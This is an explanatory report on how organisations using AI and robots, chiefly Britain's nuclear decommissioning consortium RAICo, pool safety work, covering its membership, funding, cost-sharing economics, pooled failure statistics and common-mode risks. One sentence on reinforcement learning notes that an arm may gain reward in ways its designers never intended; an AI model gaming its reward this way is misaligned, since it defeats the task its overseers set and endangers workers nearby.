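# How organisations that use AI and robots develop shared safety measures

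## What is an end-user-led consortium for AI safety?

An end-user-led consortium for AI safety is a lasting collaboration in which organisations that use AI systems or robots decide together how to make those systems safe. Suppliers, universities and regulators may take part, but the users set the goals and priorities. The main examples come from British nuclear decommissioning and from mining.

Several nuclear sites share a problem that shows why users might want such a group. Workers handle some radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container with gloves built into its wall. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) explains that training these workers is slow and expensive, that sites cannot find enough of them, and that tired people make mistakes. A robot arm could replace the worker's hands. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads,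 was studying the idea by 2019, and *Robotics Safety Philosophy* (Wallwork and Ross, 2019) sets out its plans. Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria, used a remotely controlled arm in November 2024 to help decommission a redundant glovebox, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield*. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body for fusion research, tested its own robotic glovebox at Culham and then installed it in a materials laboratory, according to RAICo's *Deployments* page.

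With a remotely controlled arm, a person still decides what to cut. If AI decides instead, the site also has to show that the software's errors would not make the work unsafe. The software might mistake one object for another and act on the mistake, or fail to notice that the glovebox has become unsafe. Each site could analyse these risks alone, but much of the reasoning about how a camera and a model can misidentify an object would apply at other sites, even though gloveboxes differ too much in design and material for a site to reuse another's analysis in full.

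### The basic terms

In this report, an end user is an organisation that uses an AI system or robot and is responsible for its effects, such as a mine, a hospital or a nuclear site. The person who operates the system or robot is called a worker. A supplier is a company that develops or sells the AI system, the robot or its parts. A safety measure is anything an organisation adopts to prevent or limit harm, such as a monitoring tool or a contract clause.

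Most of the AI in question relies on machine learning. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), examined the supervised form, in which an algorithm learns from examples that people have labelled and the trained model then classifies unlabelled examples. People don't write out the rule that the model follows, so they can't check it just by reading it.

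In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers at the University of York have studied how to apply this method safely to a robot arm that does decommissioning work in contaminated gloveboxes. A poorly chosen reward is itself a hazard, because the arm may find a way to get it that its designers did not intend.

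### Why the user has to do the proving

British nuclear safety law mostly sets goals. It fixes what the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk, must achieve, and leaves the method open. For a robot there is a practical reason to put the duty on the site. How dangerous an arm is depends on what the box contains, who stands next to it and what happens when the power fails, and the company that sold the arm controls none of that. A site may pass some governance work to its suppliers, but ONR is plain that legal accountability stays with the site. (Other sectors and countries divide liability differently.)

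The law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Roughly, a dutyholder must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. In practice, a site that wants an AI-guided arm has to compare it with gloved hands and with an arm that a worker steers.

The site sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, uses a car to explain assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. The claim is that the car is roadworthy, and the evidence includes its certificate from the MOT, Britain's annual vehicle inspection. Somebody still has to explain why a pass in April is evidence that the brakes will work in December. This is harder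 to argue for machine learning, because a change in the incoming data can alter a model's behaviour even after it has passed every test.

The site can make such a case about a bought-in product only if it is an intelligent customer, meaning a buyer with enough in-house expertise to specify, question and judge what a supplier delivers. ONR says the nuclear sector currently has limited skills to do this for AI.

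### What users know, and what they lack

Suppliers see little of how their machines perform in use. *MSHA and AEM Align on Safety Info*, in Aggregates and Mining Today, describes how US makers of mobile mining equipment receive findings from accident reports through an agreement with the federal mine safety regulator, and use them to improve designs and hazard warnings. But those reports only cover accidents. Near misses, improvised fixes and problems such as a sensor that has to be wiped clean twice a shift tend to be recorded only by the end user, or known only to its workers.

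Users also know the task and the condition of the equipment. An arm with worn motors, for example, may not move like the new one in the supplier's tests. UKAEA reports that engineers at RAICo, the robotics collaboration of Britain's nuclear site operators, copied elements of Sellafield's set-up when they began work on a system to detect sharp objects that could damage a glovebox robot. They did this so that they would encounter real problems.

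Users usually cannot see inside the model. They did not choose the training data and may have no right to inspect it. ONR warns that intellectual property issues can arise when a site asks an outside vendor for adequate evidence about its components or datasets. Most sites employ few AI specialists. A group of sites could share the cost of a small expert team, though the team would still depend on suppliers for access.

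Some gaps affect both sides. A model that looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds needs examples of flawed welds, and good manufacturing produces very few. ONR suggests considering data from other applications, or synthetic data. Users could also pool images of real flaws from several sites, which they are better placed to arrange than a supplier with a single customer.

### How to tell who leads

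The word "consortium" settles nothing. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, for instance, is a creation of the British government and the professional body BCS, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports. Four questions are more useful than the name:

- Who sets the goals? Look for whoever chose the problem, rather than whoever later commented on it.
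- Who pays? Fees, staff time and access to a working site all count.
- Who votes? Being a member and being able to carry a decision are different things.
- Who may veto a publication? This matters most when the publication says that a product failed.

Payment is probably the weakest guide to who leads a consortium, because public money supports groups of every kind. But sometimes payment brings votes directly. The Open Source Robotics Alliance (OSRA), which oversees widely used robot software, reserves committee seats for its membership tiers, and its *New TGC Members elected for 2025* (2025) lists NVIDIA in a platinum seat and Huawei and Bosch in gold ones. At euRobotics, a European association, industry and research each hold 12 of the 24 board seats. End users are one sub-category on the industry side, alongside large robot manufacturers and component providers, so they have a voice but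 can hardly be said to lead.

A consortium can reasonably be called end-user-led if its users can make decisions that suppliers oppose, and if no supplier can stop them from publishing unfavourable information about its product. RAICo, which UKAEA calls "end user-led", has no commercial robot supplier among its five members: UKAEA, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, Sellafield Ltd, AWE Nuclear Security Technologies and the University of Manchester.

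### Supplier groups

The best-known body for cooperation on AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, is a supplier group. It is a non-profit that works on severe risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. Its *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a firm must show that it can develop such models or deploy them at scale, and commit to at least three years of financial support, requirements that most hospitals and mines could not meet.

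The Frontier Model Forum is funded by fees from its members, which are AI suppliers, and its board consists of their representatives, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Member firms also shape what outsiders learn. One Forum paper, based on preliminary thinking across the member firms, sorts results from biological safety tests into those to make public, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. There are decent reasons for secrecy about biological weapons, but the suppliers still decide what to disclose.

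The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a useful way to share information. Under an agreement from March 2025, they exchange information about security flaws, attempted attacks and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 credits these exchanges with helping firms improve their safeguards. The next step is a trial with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". The exchanges also have a commercial use. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have coordinated through the Forum to share information on rivals that copy their models by training on the outputs. All of this concerns risks and losses tied to the model itself, and does not cover hazards specific to one workplace, such as a robot arm cutting the wrong object in a particular glovebox.

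In September 2026 the same three companies were planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In a dispute among suppliers rather than end users, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that everyone accepts that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

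### Standards committees, regulators' programmes and customer groups

In a formal standards committee, countries hold the votes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up its committee on earth-moving machinery in 1968, and the committee's work includes safety requirements and test methods. In a 2024 presentation from Caterpillar, the machine maker, Eric Moughler counted 24 participating countries, 19 observers and 184 published standards. ISO lists him as the committee's chair until the end of 2029. A mining company that wants to change a standard has to work through a national delegation, which also includes manufacturers and others. The resulting standard has more authority than any private group can give its own requirements, so a user group may draft requirements first and then take them to the committee.

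ONR's recent work on AI was a regulatory sandbox, a bounded exercise in which regulators and companies examine a new technology together without making a formal decision on it. It resembled a user consortium in that ten partners took part and four dutyholders, including Sellafield, supplied the applications discussed. But ONR led the work, and the Regulatory Innovation Office, another arm of government, funded it. The published report gives ONR's views; the partners commented, but the timetable limited their input. The project ended in March 2026 after seven months, with a review to follow about a year later.

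Suppliers also hold meetings for their customers. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, hosts an annual Users Group Meeting at its Wisconsin headquarters. Customers at such events share their experiences and press for changes, sometimes successfully. But Epic sets the agenda and decides what to build, and hospitals that use a competitor's product do not attend. This makes such meetings poorly suited to addressing safety problems common to several suppliers' products.

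### What a consortium can produce

The most obvious product of a consortium is pooled incident data. Members record failures and near misses from several sites in the same way, so that events that happen once in ten years at each site begin to form a pattern. Members can also agree on what a machine must do and require it of every supplier, as mining companies have done for vehicle safety systems.

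A group can also write a safety argument for its members to reuse, with gaps to fill in for each site. The glovebox study by Mulvana and colleagues was partly an attempt at such a template, based on real hardware with an imagined layer of AI. Anderson and Dennis (2023) also wrote a safety case for a hypothetical AI robot, to give site operators, ONR, industry and academics a concrete example to discuss. Neither gives permission to operate a robot, and the arguments still need evidence from the site where the robot will work.

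Some products are physical, such as RAICo1, a test site in Whitehaven. According to UKAEA's *RAICo* page, it has water tanks for underwater vehicles and remotely operated gloveboxes for simulated hazardous waste. Because the waste is simulated, a mistake there releases nothing radioactive. The same workshops can also produce software tools, such as the sharp-object detector.

RAICo has given prospective suppliers example contract terms to read before they bid. For AI, a shared clause could require a supplier to hand over test evidence or give notice before it updates a model. ONR wants supply arrangements to allow for secure and traceable updates, because a software change can invalidate a safety case.

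## Why do separate firms' projects fragment, and what can one shared goal change?

Contract clauses, safety case templates and test results can all help organisations that did nothing to produce them. That is good for safety, but it makes the money harder to raise. The argument for one consortium with one goal starts from this difficulty and runs roughly as follows:

1. Several end users face much the same hazard from much the same kind of machine.
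2. A measure against that hazard costs a lot to develop and little to copy.
3. A user that develops it alone pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit, so it does too little or nothing.
4. Any one site sees few failures, so a user on its own learns slowly and cannot prove much.
5. Users that do act alone write different rules, and suppliers then have to satisfy all of them.
6. A small group can overcome these problems by agreement.
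7. The group is more likely to succeed if it commits to one stated outcome than if each member brings its own project.

Economics and statistics give fair support to most of this list, but the claim about one stated outcome is a hypothesis with much less support.

### Cost: an illustration with five firms

In an invented example, a safety tool that recognises sharp objects costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five firms. A firm that developed it alone would pay 10 for a benefit of 4, so no firm develops it, even though it would be worth 20 to the five together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 2 and gains 2 overall.

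If one firm stays out and still gets the tool, it gains 4, twice what it would gain by joining, while the others pay 2.5 each and gain 1.5. This is free-riding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as receiving a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. The table shows what happens as more firms stay out.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each firm that stays out |
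|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

If only three of the five firms pay, each of the three still gains a little, and each knows that if it left, the remaining two would lose money and give up. So the free-riding could stop there, with three firms paying for a project that benefits all five. The three can't punish the other two by refusing to go ahead, because each would lose its own gain of 0.67. In practice, the five may spend years waiting to see which three will pay.

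In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on the theory he published in 1965, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) argued that a common interest gives no individual member of a group a reason to help advance it. He named two conditions that can each be enough to make a group act. The first is small size. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group also have reason to bargain, because each member's choice visibly affects the others. The second condition is what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. For example, professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance.

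Five nuclear sites are a small group in this sense, but a country's hospitals probably are not. Members of a group rarely benefit equally, though. If the tool is worth 12 to one large site and 2 to each of four small ones, the total is still 20, but the large site will now build it alone and the small ones will pay nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small".

James Buchanan, who brought clubs into economic theory, wanted members to pay according to what a shared good is worth to them (Marciano, 2021, *James Buchanan*). Charging each site half of its benefit would give fees of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which cover the cost and leave every site better off. But each site would then have a reason to understate its benefit, a problem Paul Samuelson had already pointed out.

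A club good is one that many people can use together but from which the club can exclude those who don't pay, like a private swimming pool. If the five firms can keep the tool to themselves, a firm that stays out gains nothing, and joining is worth 2. A consortium can restrict access to a test site or an incident database, but it can hardly stop others from using a contract clause once it has published the wording. Excluding firms from a safety measure also creates risks. A worker at a non-member site may get hurt because the site lacks the measure, and an accident there could bring new restrictions on members too. A sensible compromise might be to publish the rules and reserve the workshop, the data and the expert staff for members.

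Another option is an agreement that takes effect only if all five firms sign. A firm that refuses then gets no tool, so it can't free-ride on the other four.

Suppliers can spread the cost of the work over every customer, so leaving it to them looks simpler. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit, but the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. So a firm may well pay for safety on its own if customers choose partly on safety. Nuclear sites don't win customers from one another, so they probably face little of that pressure.

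The 2025 paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers legal compulsion instead. It argues that firms probably do too little exploratory research on AI safety, because the costs come up front and others also benefit from the results. A law requiring AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would in effect force them into a joint research venture.

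### Learning from failures that seldom happen

Lessons can also stay inside the firm that learned them, even when nobody is trying to save money. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. The crew reported the ambiguous chart to United's new internal safety programme, according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). Other United pilots and the Federal Aviation Administration learned of the danger, but there was no accepted way to warn other airlines quickly.

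Coal mines seem to learn much more from their own fatal accidents than from those at other mines. Peter Madsen studied fatal accidents in American mines from 1983 to 2006 and concluded, in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, that mining organisations learn from other organisations' disasters as well as their own. A summary from BYU, Madsen's university, reports that a fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. At other mines the cut was 2.5 to 3 per cent.

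Better communication between mines may not close this gap. Madsen suggested that a death acts as a wake-up call, which makes people take more care over procedures they already have. A report from another company may not have that effect, however efficiently a consortium circulates it. Still, cutting fatal accidents by 2.5 per cent at each of 1,000 mines with equal risk would prevent about 30 times as many as cutting them by 85 per cent at one of those mines.

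Madsen also estimated that a mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. Five mines together would have one about every 50 years, which is too few to learn much from. This complicates the argument for consortia, because rare events are easiest to study in a large group, where costs are harder to share.

A small group has to learn more from each event or create events of its own. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews both strategies, describing them as experiencing an event more richly and simulating experience. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends treating a single incident as a detailed story instead of one data point, and having people with different expertise and backgrounds interpret it. A consortium can supply those people, and a shared test site such as RAICo1 lets them stage failures that no member has had yet. However,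 *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* warns that people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. Staff at a site that is proud of its record may think this way.

### Evidence: an illustration with 10,000 hours

A site also has to show that failures are rare. Suppose a robot has run for n hours without a failure, and that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of a failure-free record is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of such a record would be less than 5 per cent, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

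If five firms have each run the same robot for 2,000 hours, about a year of single-shift work, with no failures, each can claim a failure rate below 3/2,000, or 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If they pool their records, they have 10,000 hours and the bound drops to 0.3. A firm on its own would need another four years to reach that bound. Pooling helps even if the combined records include one failure, since the bound would then be about 0.47 per 1,000 hours.

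This arithmetic treats the five robots as one robot doing one job. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a constant rate may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Thoroughly retraining the model or moving to another country can change the rate.

Software updates are the most obvious problem for pooled evidence. If the supplier replaces the model after 1,500 hours at each site, only the last 500 hours at each come from the new version. That leaves 2,500 pooled hours and a bound of 1.2 per 1,000, not much better than each firm could claim alone before the update. The earlier hours might still count for something if engineers knew how the old and new failure rates were related, and Zhao and colleagues offer a method for using partial knowledge of this relationship. Such knowledge is hard to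 get for machine learning. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), data from earlier versions probably cannot support a reliability claim, because the models are so hard to explain.

Differences between sites are harder to spot. Suppose four sites have a failure rate close to zero and the fifth, where dust settles on the camera, has a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours. The fifth would still run for 2,000 hours without a failure about one time in seven. If it did, the firms would announce a pooled upper bound of 0.3 failures per 1,000 hours. That bound would be correct for the average across the sites, which is 0.2, but people at the dusty site would face a rate more than three times the bound.

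Differences between tasks cause the same problem. An arm that moves empty containers builds up hours quickly, but those hours are poor evidence about cutting pipe. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) models the failure probability separately for each road condition. Doing the same for each robot task would represent the evidence more accurately, but it would split up the 10,000 hours again.

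The firms also need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. They show that such coarse data can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Ideally, the log would hold the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions for every decision. If the monitor brakes, someone also has to work out what would have happened without braking. Firms that start pooling data after years of keeping separate records will probably find that much of their older data lacks these details.

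Even under perfect conditions, 0.3 per 1,000 hours is a modest claim, ruling out only failures more frequent than about one every 20 months of single-shift work. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues give an example target of one fatal event in ten billion miles. Demonstrating that by the 3/n rule would take 30 billion miles without a death. Pooled hours can strengthen a safety case, but where the consequences of failure are severe, most of the support has to come from design and verification.

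### Requirements: an illustration with six suppliers

Suppose five users each consider products from six suppliers. If every user has its own rules, 30 assessments are needed. Under common rules, each supplier needs only one assessment, and each user then checks its chosen product on its own site. That makes six assessments and five site checks. A sixth user would add six assessments under separate rules, but only one site check under common rules.

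A common assessment has to cover everybody's needs, so it will cost more than one of the old assessments, which reduces the saving. If a site check costs the same as an old assessment, the saving disappears once the common assessment costs a little over four times that amount. Somebody also has to negotiate the rules within the limits of competition law. Site checks are still necessary because each dutyholder remains responsible for the risk on its own site.

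Separate rules also cause harm that the count does not include. A supplier that must meet five sets of rules may build five variants of its product. The firms then no longer run the same robot, so they cannot properly pool their hours.

### What a single goal adds to sharing

Firms could share costs, records and rules without a single goal, while each pursued its own projects. To see what a shared goal might add, suppose members aimed to have AI-guided arms doing the cutting work in gloveboxes at three of their sites by 2030, with no worker's hands in the box and a safety case that each site has accepted.

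A shared goal gives members a test for choosing projects, and so a polite way to say no. When each member brings its own proposal, members have good reason to trade support, and the budget can end up spread over ten small projects with one sponsor each. With the glovebox goal, members can ask whether the arms could go into service without the proposed work. The arms might well need a sharp-object detector, but they would not need a walking inspection robot, however good it was.

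A shared goal also gives members a common measure of success. They could count the hours that workers spend with their hands in gloveboxes and the sharp objects that the detector misses per 1,000 hours of cutting. They would have to define a miss in the same way, which they also need to do to pool evidence. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) argue that people learning from rare events have to trade off validity, meaning how well their understanding helps them predict and control events, against how widely they share that understanding. Members could therefore agree on a measure because it embarrasses none of them, and it may be less valid as a result.

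A specific purpose may also make data easier to release. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) found that people in driverless-car companies regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage. The datasets took so much work to produce that sharing them was political even within one company. A general appeal to share gives a manager little reason to overcome these obstacles. A manager can more easily agree to a request for images of the objects a detector missed if their own site is about to install that detector. End users in decommissioning also face less commercial risk from sharing with each other than rival carmakers do, though they have other kinds of secrets.

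Finally, members know when to stop, so they can lend staff for a limited period. They will also notice if 2029 arrives and no arm is in service. Someone still has to look after the project's data and rules after it closes, because safety lessons can fade. In the mines Madsen studied, the protective effect of a fatal accident had vanished after about five years, which he linked to staff turnover of 37 per cent a year.

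RAICo describes itself as a "single, integrated team". Its director, Kirsty Hewitson, said when AWE joined that the members could deliver better outcomes "far more efficiently than any of us could alone". Her statement summarises the hypothesis, but she has an obvious interest in its being true.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a group with many separate projects that shared as much data, and put as many safety measures into use, as a single-goal group of similar size and budget. It would also count against the hypothesis if firms that worked alone ended up with compatible rules because their suppliers or a standards committee pressed them to. And if each site had to rework a joint tool so heavily that it might as well have built its own, that would mean the sites never really had the same problem.

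Members of a group with a shared goal might have fewer accidents for reasons other than the goal. Careful firms may be more likely to join, and a group can most easily agree on one goal when the problem is well understood and perhaps partly solved. A fair test would compare members with similar firms outside the group, before and after it began. The long-running programmes in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals come closest to allowing this comparison. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited. Those developers supply AI, but nothing suggests that the evidence is better for organisations that use it.

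### Objections and replies

Common rules may sink to the level that the least willing member will accept, especially where each member has a veto. A consortium can instead decide by majority, or treat its rules as a minimum that any member may exceed. But standard products then tend to meet only the minimum, and a site that wants more has to pay for a special version. British law helps somewhat, because a site that meets the common rules must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable.

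A shared flaw is more worrying. Suppose a product has a hidden defect and any one assessment has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If five users assess the product separately and keep their findings to themselves, an average of 1.5 sites will install it. If they rely on one common assessment, there is a 30 per cent chance that all five will install it, so the average is still 1.5. The common assessment doesn't raise the expected number of defective installations, but it makes them more likely to occur together. All five sites might then have to stop work at once, with no unaffected site to take over or serve as a comparison.

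Members can partly solve this by using some of the work they save to have each supplier independently assessed a second time. Two assessments of each supplier, plus the five site checks, make 17 pieces of work instead of 30, and the chance of missing the defect falls to 9 per cent. Members can also install each update at one site first and wait before installing it at the others.

The 9 per cent depends on the two assessors making different mistakes, which is a lot to assume if both rely on AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 programs from one specification. The programs shared a substantial number of failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that systems built on the same base model can also fail together on the same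 input, and that their agreement may then look like reliability. But shared failures weaken the case for separate projects too, because five sites with five different suppliers may unknowingly share a flaw if the suppliers all built on one model. A consortium can at least ask every supplier which model it used.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this worry algorithmic monoculture, and have mostly discussed it in connection with hiring and lending. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems with shared components come to exclude the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the critics have overstated the problem, partly because with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without whether employers use one algorithm or many. That argument doesn't apply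 to safety, because the number of accidents isn't fixed. The paper also argues that when every outcome comes from one algorithm, people can more easily trace a fault to it and remove it, which does apply to safety.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of variety more seriously, arguing that a single algorithm wastes the information several different ones would provide and tends to favour familiar options over exploring uncertain ones. A consortium could make the same mistake by backing a camera-based detector when a force sensor in the gripper would have worked better. The usual reply is that members can agree on the outcome and pay two teams to try different methods. Hedden and Raghavan similarly propose combining many algorithms into one, though they doubt whether this is practical. The obstacle for a small consortium is money, since a second team may cost as much as the first.

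A goal can also draw attention away from hazards it doesn't mention. If members count only the hours workers spend with their hands in gloveboxes, they may overlook the technicians who have to repair a contaminated robot arm. Members can list other hazards that must not get worse and measure those too, and each site keeps its legal duties. This only partly solves the problem, because experts working on the arm are not working on fire or ventilation, and a site may have only a few of them.

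The opposite mistake is to set a goal too broad to rule anything out. "Safe and trustworthy AI" would admit almost any project a member proposed. Members can test a goal by looking for a reasonable proposal that it excludes. RAICo's stated purpose is to bring robotics and AI into decommissioning and fusion to keep people safe, reduce costs and accelerate the work. A cutting tool could qualify by speeding up the work without making the site safer, or by making the site safer while slowing the work. The purpose as stated therefore excludes little, and members have to do any real selection when they choose their projects.

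## How do Britain's nuclear site operators pool their robotics and AI work?

RAICo's members began with experience from two earlier programmes. University researchers ran one of them, and organisations responsible for nuclear sites led the other.

### The programmes before RAICo

The university programme, Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), ran from 2017 to 2022 under Barry Lennox of the University of Manchester. Bruno Vilhena Adorno, a Manchester roboticist who was then RAICo's interim academic lead, calls RAIN the precursor to RAICo in the slides *RAICo – Past, Present, and Future*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, spent £46 million on RAIN and three other hubs to move academic robotics into industry, according to UKAEA's *RAICo Supplier Event* (2023).

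RAIN's researchers needed staff at nuclear sites to show them what robots should do. In 2019 staff at Dounreay, a former reactor site in the north of Scotland, invited a team to see the problems they faced. The NDA's *Robots helping to solve decommissioning challenges* describes how the two groups picked a laboratory ventilation duct for a trial. The team fitted its robot, Lyra, with a remote reboot switch and a winch to drag it out if it got stuck on debris, according to World Nuclear News' *UK developing robots to assist with decommissioning*.

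The other programme, LongOps, followed a 2019 agreement between the British and Japanese prime ministers. UKRI, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the damaged Fukushima Daiichi reactors, shared the £12 million cost equally, and UKAEA led the work. In UKAEA's *LongOps Project Report* (2025), its executive director, Rob Buckingham, recalls that the first challenge was to find partners with similar needs, schedules and budgets, and the capacity to work together. That took six months of intense discussion. The theory of small groups in the previous section assumes that such a group already exists, but somebody had to assemble this one. Sellafield's head of robotics, Rav Chunilal, credits LongOps with laying the foundations for RAICo.

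RAICo's first three-year programme began in April 2022, and the Whitehaven test site opened the same year. In March 2023 UKAEA gave the University of Manchester a £200,000 research contract so that the university could start work before the partners formally signed their collaboration agreement.

### What the five members bring

UKAEA contributes its experience of operating equipment remotely. Its staff have spent more than 30,000 hours operating remote equipment inside JET, a large fusion machine in Oxfordshire that is now being dismantled, and they train remote handling teams in Britain, Sweden and Japan, according to UKAEA's *RACE Annual 2025* (2025). UKAEA also buys goods and services for all the partners.

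The NDA is responsible for cleaning up 17 of Britain's oldest nuclear sites. It has a legal duty to research decommissioning and share the findings (NDA, 2025). This eases the free-riding problem, because one of the main funders has to share its research anyway. Sellafield Ltd, which the NDA owns, runs the largest site. It contributes money, hazardous jobs that need doing, and workers who know those jobs.

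The University of Manchester develops ideas that are not yet ready for use on a site, and helps other universities join the work. It has based three academics and about ten other staff and students at Whitehaven.

AWE joined RAICo in the first half of 2025. UKAEA still counted four members at a showcase that February, and NDA named AWE among the participating organisations in a contract notice on 9 June. RAICo welcomed AWE's expertise and clearly defined needs, but put most emphasis on access to its decommissioning sites, where engineers could test equipment without relying only on simulated conditions. Real sites can present difficulties that the builders of a mock-up did not think to include. AWE's sites also differ from NDA's, so a tool that works at both is less likely to depend on conditions specific to Sellafield.

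### Money, decisions and ownership

RAICo does not appear to have published its total budget or its collaboration agreement, so outsiders can't tell how the members vote, or whether one of them could stop the others from publishing a bad test result. Those are two of the first section's four suggested questions about any consortium.

Contract notices show part of RAICo's funding. NDA's *RAICo Phase 2* (2025) records a payment to UKAEA of £7.5 million before tax for work from June 2025 to March 2030, or about £1.6 million a year. Two contracts that UKAEA placed for RAICo's work in the second half of 2025, one for software and one for academic research, also total about £1.6 million. They would use up an average year of NDA's money, leaving nothing for RAICo's own engineers or building, so other members are almost certainly paying too.

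NDA awarded its contract without a competition. It had said in an earlier notice that it believed the contract was exempt as a "horizontal arrangement", a category for cooperation between public bodies. A group of private firms could not use that exemption.

RAICo aimed to spend half of its first budget with outside suppliers, so it matters who owns what they produce. Under rules UKAEA presented in 2023, a firm providing a professional service keeps the rights to any new results, and UKAEA gets a licence that it can extend to others. When a firm supplies goods, UKAEA normally owns the new results. In both cases, each side keeps what it already owned. The unpublished agreement presumably covers how the members divide rights among themselves.

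These rules can leave all the members dependent on one company. UKAEA chose Generic Robotics to develop some control software for LongOps, and another firm, TOIA, later acquired the rights. When UKAEA wanted more development in 2025, it awarded TOIA £680,207.50 without a competition, saying that only the owner of the rights could do the work (UKAEA's *Unified DTIL Engine* (2025)).

The University of Manchester is in a similar position. UKAEA's *RAICo Academic Research Theme 2* (2025) justifies a £900,000 contract with the university partly on the grounds that another research provider would have to repeat earlier work and would produce results incompatible with RAICo's existing tools. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but a consortium trying to avoid having five incompatible systems may end up with a shared system that it can't easily move to another provider.

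### From one site's problem to a shared tool

RAICo divides its technical work into four themes:

- Remote handling covers the robot arms and controls that let people work from outside a hazardous area.
- Size reduction means cutting up equipment and waste for storage or transport.
- Robotics and AI data, or RAID, combines old site records with new readings that robots collect.
- Digital infrastructure provides software for planning, rehearsing, carrying out and reviewing a job.

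None of the themes is devoted to safety, although the academic research includes verification and safety cases. Some projects in the themes tackle incompatibility directly. In 2023, for example, UKAEA planned to buy a hand controller that would work with several different robot arms.

A simulator for the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, one of Sellafield's oldest waste stores, is the clearest example of a local problem leading to a shared tool. A robot arm at the silo unbolts empty containers, bolts up full ones and swabs them for contamination. When engineers change its software or tools, programmers have to enter the robot's cell in air-fed suits and two pairs of gloves. Testing a typical upgrade takes ten days.

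Nuclear Engineering International's *Simulators and waste handling* traces the project to a visit by Sellafield staff to UKAEA's robotics centre at Culham, where they saw a virtual version of the two-armed manipulator from JET. They wanted something similar, but had no specialists in robotics and 3D visualisation to build it. Sellafield supplied laser scans and the original design drawings, which RAICo's engineers used to reconstruct the cell in software they already had. The engineers then added a commercial simulator of the robot. After six months of validation, they demonstrated the result at Whitehaven in March 2025, and a working version moved to Sellafield's engineering centre.

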